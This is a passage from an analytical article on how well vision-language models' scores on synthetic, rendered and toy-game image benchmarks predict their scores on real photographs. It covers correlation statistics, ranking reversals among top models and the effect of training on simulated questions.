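- For reading a tape measure, they took 84 photographs of everyday objects with a tape held against them, which gave 133 readings. An answer had to be within an eighth of an inch.
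- For naming the visible side of a car, they used 117 photographs of damaged vehicles.
- For judging how severe a car's damage is, they used 63 photographs.

Across 22 models, the Spearman correlation between the rendered and real scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, with the lowest value for damage severity. Unrelated rankings would produce correlations this high at most once in 500 trials. The tasks also had the same order of difficulty on both kinds of image, from reading the tape (hardest) to naming the side of the car (easiest). On average, the models read the tape correctly only 11% of the time on rendered images, and this failure also carried over to real ones.

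The real photographs match the synthetic images only approximately. The rendered tape measures stand next to solar panels, while the real ones are held against things like monitors, benches and tables. One researcher labeled all the car photographs, and an answer about the side of the car counted as correct if it named any side in view. The samples are also small. If a model is right on 60% of 63 photographs, its accuracy has a standard error of about six percentage points. This noise tends to lower the correlation, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.63.

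*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) matches synthetic tasks to real ones by the reasoning they require rather than by their appearance. The synthetic tasks come from programs for 18 toy games and puzzles, such as counting stacked blocks, following the faces of a rolling cube and playing the board game Mancala. The test has 1,000 questions generated by these programs and 400 questions about real photographs, videos and scenes photographed from several sides. One real task combines instructions from IKEA manuals with videos of people assembling the furniture. Both sets cover four abilities: fine-grained perception, spatial reasoning, reasoning with constraints, and planning a sequence of steps.

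Liu and colleagues tested 22 open models with between 2 and 35 billion parameters and three leading commercial ones. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between scores on the toy games and on real tasks were both 0.935. They conclude that the games capture differences between models that also appear in real tasks, but add that the correlation does not show that models solve the two kinds of task by the same internal process.

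### What a high correlation proves

Neither correlation depends on how high the scores are, so adding 20 points to every real score would leave both unchanged. In Game2Real-Bench, 23 of the 25 models scored higher on the real questions than on the toy ones, and the other two, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, scored lower. The correlation of 0.935 is therefore evidence only about how models rank, and doesn't establish that a model that succeeds or fails on the toy questions will do the same on the real ones.

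A high correlation can also arise when two tests have little in common. A model with 2 billion parameters does worse than a leading commercial model on almost any test. Suppose that each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a separate skill that matters only for that test, and that the skills are unrelated. If the skills vary equally on both tests, the expected correlation between the scores is

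*r* = σ²(general) / [σ²(general) + σ²(specific)],

where σ² is the variance across models. If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points and the specific skills have one of 4 points, *r* is 225/(225 + 16), or 0.93. The two tests would then rank the models almost identically even though the specific skills they require are unrelated. If all the models had similar general ability, with a standard deviation of 4 points, *r* would fall to 0.5.

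Liu and colleagues published scores for each ability, which can be used to check whether the toy games measure particular abilities. If they do, toy perception scores should predict real perception scores better than toy planning scores do. The Spearman correlation between toy and real scores averages 0.82 when both measure the same ability and 0.79 when they measure different ones. Toy scores for reasoning with constraints predict real perception best, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for toy perception.

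Most of the agreement in Game2Real-Bench could therefore come from differences in general ability. The games may also measure particular abilities, but the check could have missed this because each ability score on real images is based on only 100 questions and many tasks require more than one ability.

One general factor is how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 28.3% across all Game2Real-Bench questions with its reasoning mode off and 69.8% with it on. Reasoning would help on most tests, so a gain this large can move a model far up both rankings.

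General ability does not make every pair of tests agree, however. On RealityBench's rendered images, the correlation between models' scores on reading text and on judging small parts and spatial relations was only 0.23. The correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 between rendered and real versions of the same task are therefore more informative than they would be if all the scores rose and fell together. But the correlation between judging and measuring, which are different skills, was 0.61 on the rendered images, close to the 0.63 between rendered and real damage severity. Correlating scores on each rendered task with scores on the real versions of the other two would show how much of the agreement is specific to the task.

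This would also explain the low agreement that Shrestha and colleagues found. Their six models were small networks trained on one dataset at a time, with the same image features, so they probably differed less in general ability than today's models do. The remaining differences came from the models' designs and did not carry over from CLEVR to photographs.

### Reversals among the best models

People choosing a model usually compare a few strong ones, whose general abilities are similar. The table gives Game2Real-Bench scores in percent for five models. The overall scores weight each ability by its number of questions.

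| Model | Perception: toy | Perception: real | Overall: toy | Overall: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.9 | 57.0 | 73.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.6 | 67.0 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.8 | 59.0 | 26.4 | 45.0 |

On perception, GPT-5.6-Sol leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 18 points on the toy questions and trails it by 9 on the real ones. The toy lead is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The deficit on real questions is only about 1.3 standard errors, so Gemini may not be better there. But the 27-point change is about three standard errors, so the toy lead probably did not carry over to real questions.

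Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, gives even stronger reason to doubt that results on synthetic images hold for real ones. It scored 33 points lower than GPT-5.6-Sol on toy perception but two points higher on real perception.

The overall scores show the same problem in a milder form. GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini by 15 points on the toy questions but trailed it by two on the real ones. Among the six models with the highest toy scores, the Spearman correlation between toy and real scores is 0.54. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but a correlation of 0.935 would clearly overstate how well the toy games rank the top models.

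The toy games separate strong models from weak ones. The same nine models take the top nine places on both sets of questions. A researcher could reasonably use the games to decide which models to test on real images, but should not use them to choose among the top models.

### Training on simulated images

Synthetic images can also serve as training data. Liu and colleagues trained three open models on only FlowBench's 420,000 simulated questions. Accuracy on the real images rose by 16.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 19.9 for LLaVA-OV-2-8B and 25.0 for Qwen3.5-9B.

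This shows that models can learn something useful for real images from simulated ones, but not that an unchanged model's score on simulated images predicts its score on real ones. FlowBench's simulated questions, for example, helped as training data but gave misleading results for GPT-6 Astra when used as a test.

A gain on real images may also come from a shortcut that both datasets share. The program that generated FlowBench's simulated questions favored movements that change the answer, and the movement also changes the answer to 73% of the real test questions. A model could therefore gain on both by avoiding the answer that fits the original picture. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-8B also gained 17.9 points on real pictures taken after the movement, which don't require it to imagine any change. It had evidently become better at questions about positions in a picture,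 though unevenly. Its accuracy at naming the three closest objects rose from 7.9% to 58.0%, but its accuracy at counting nearby objects fell from 38.2% to 29.5%.
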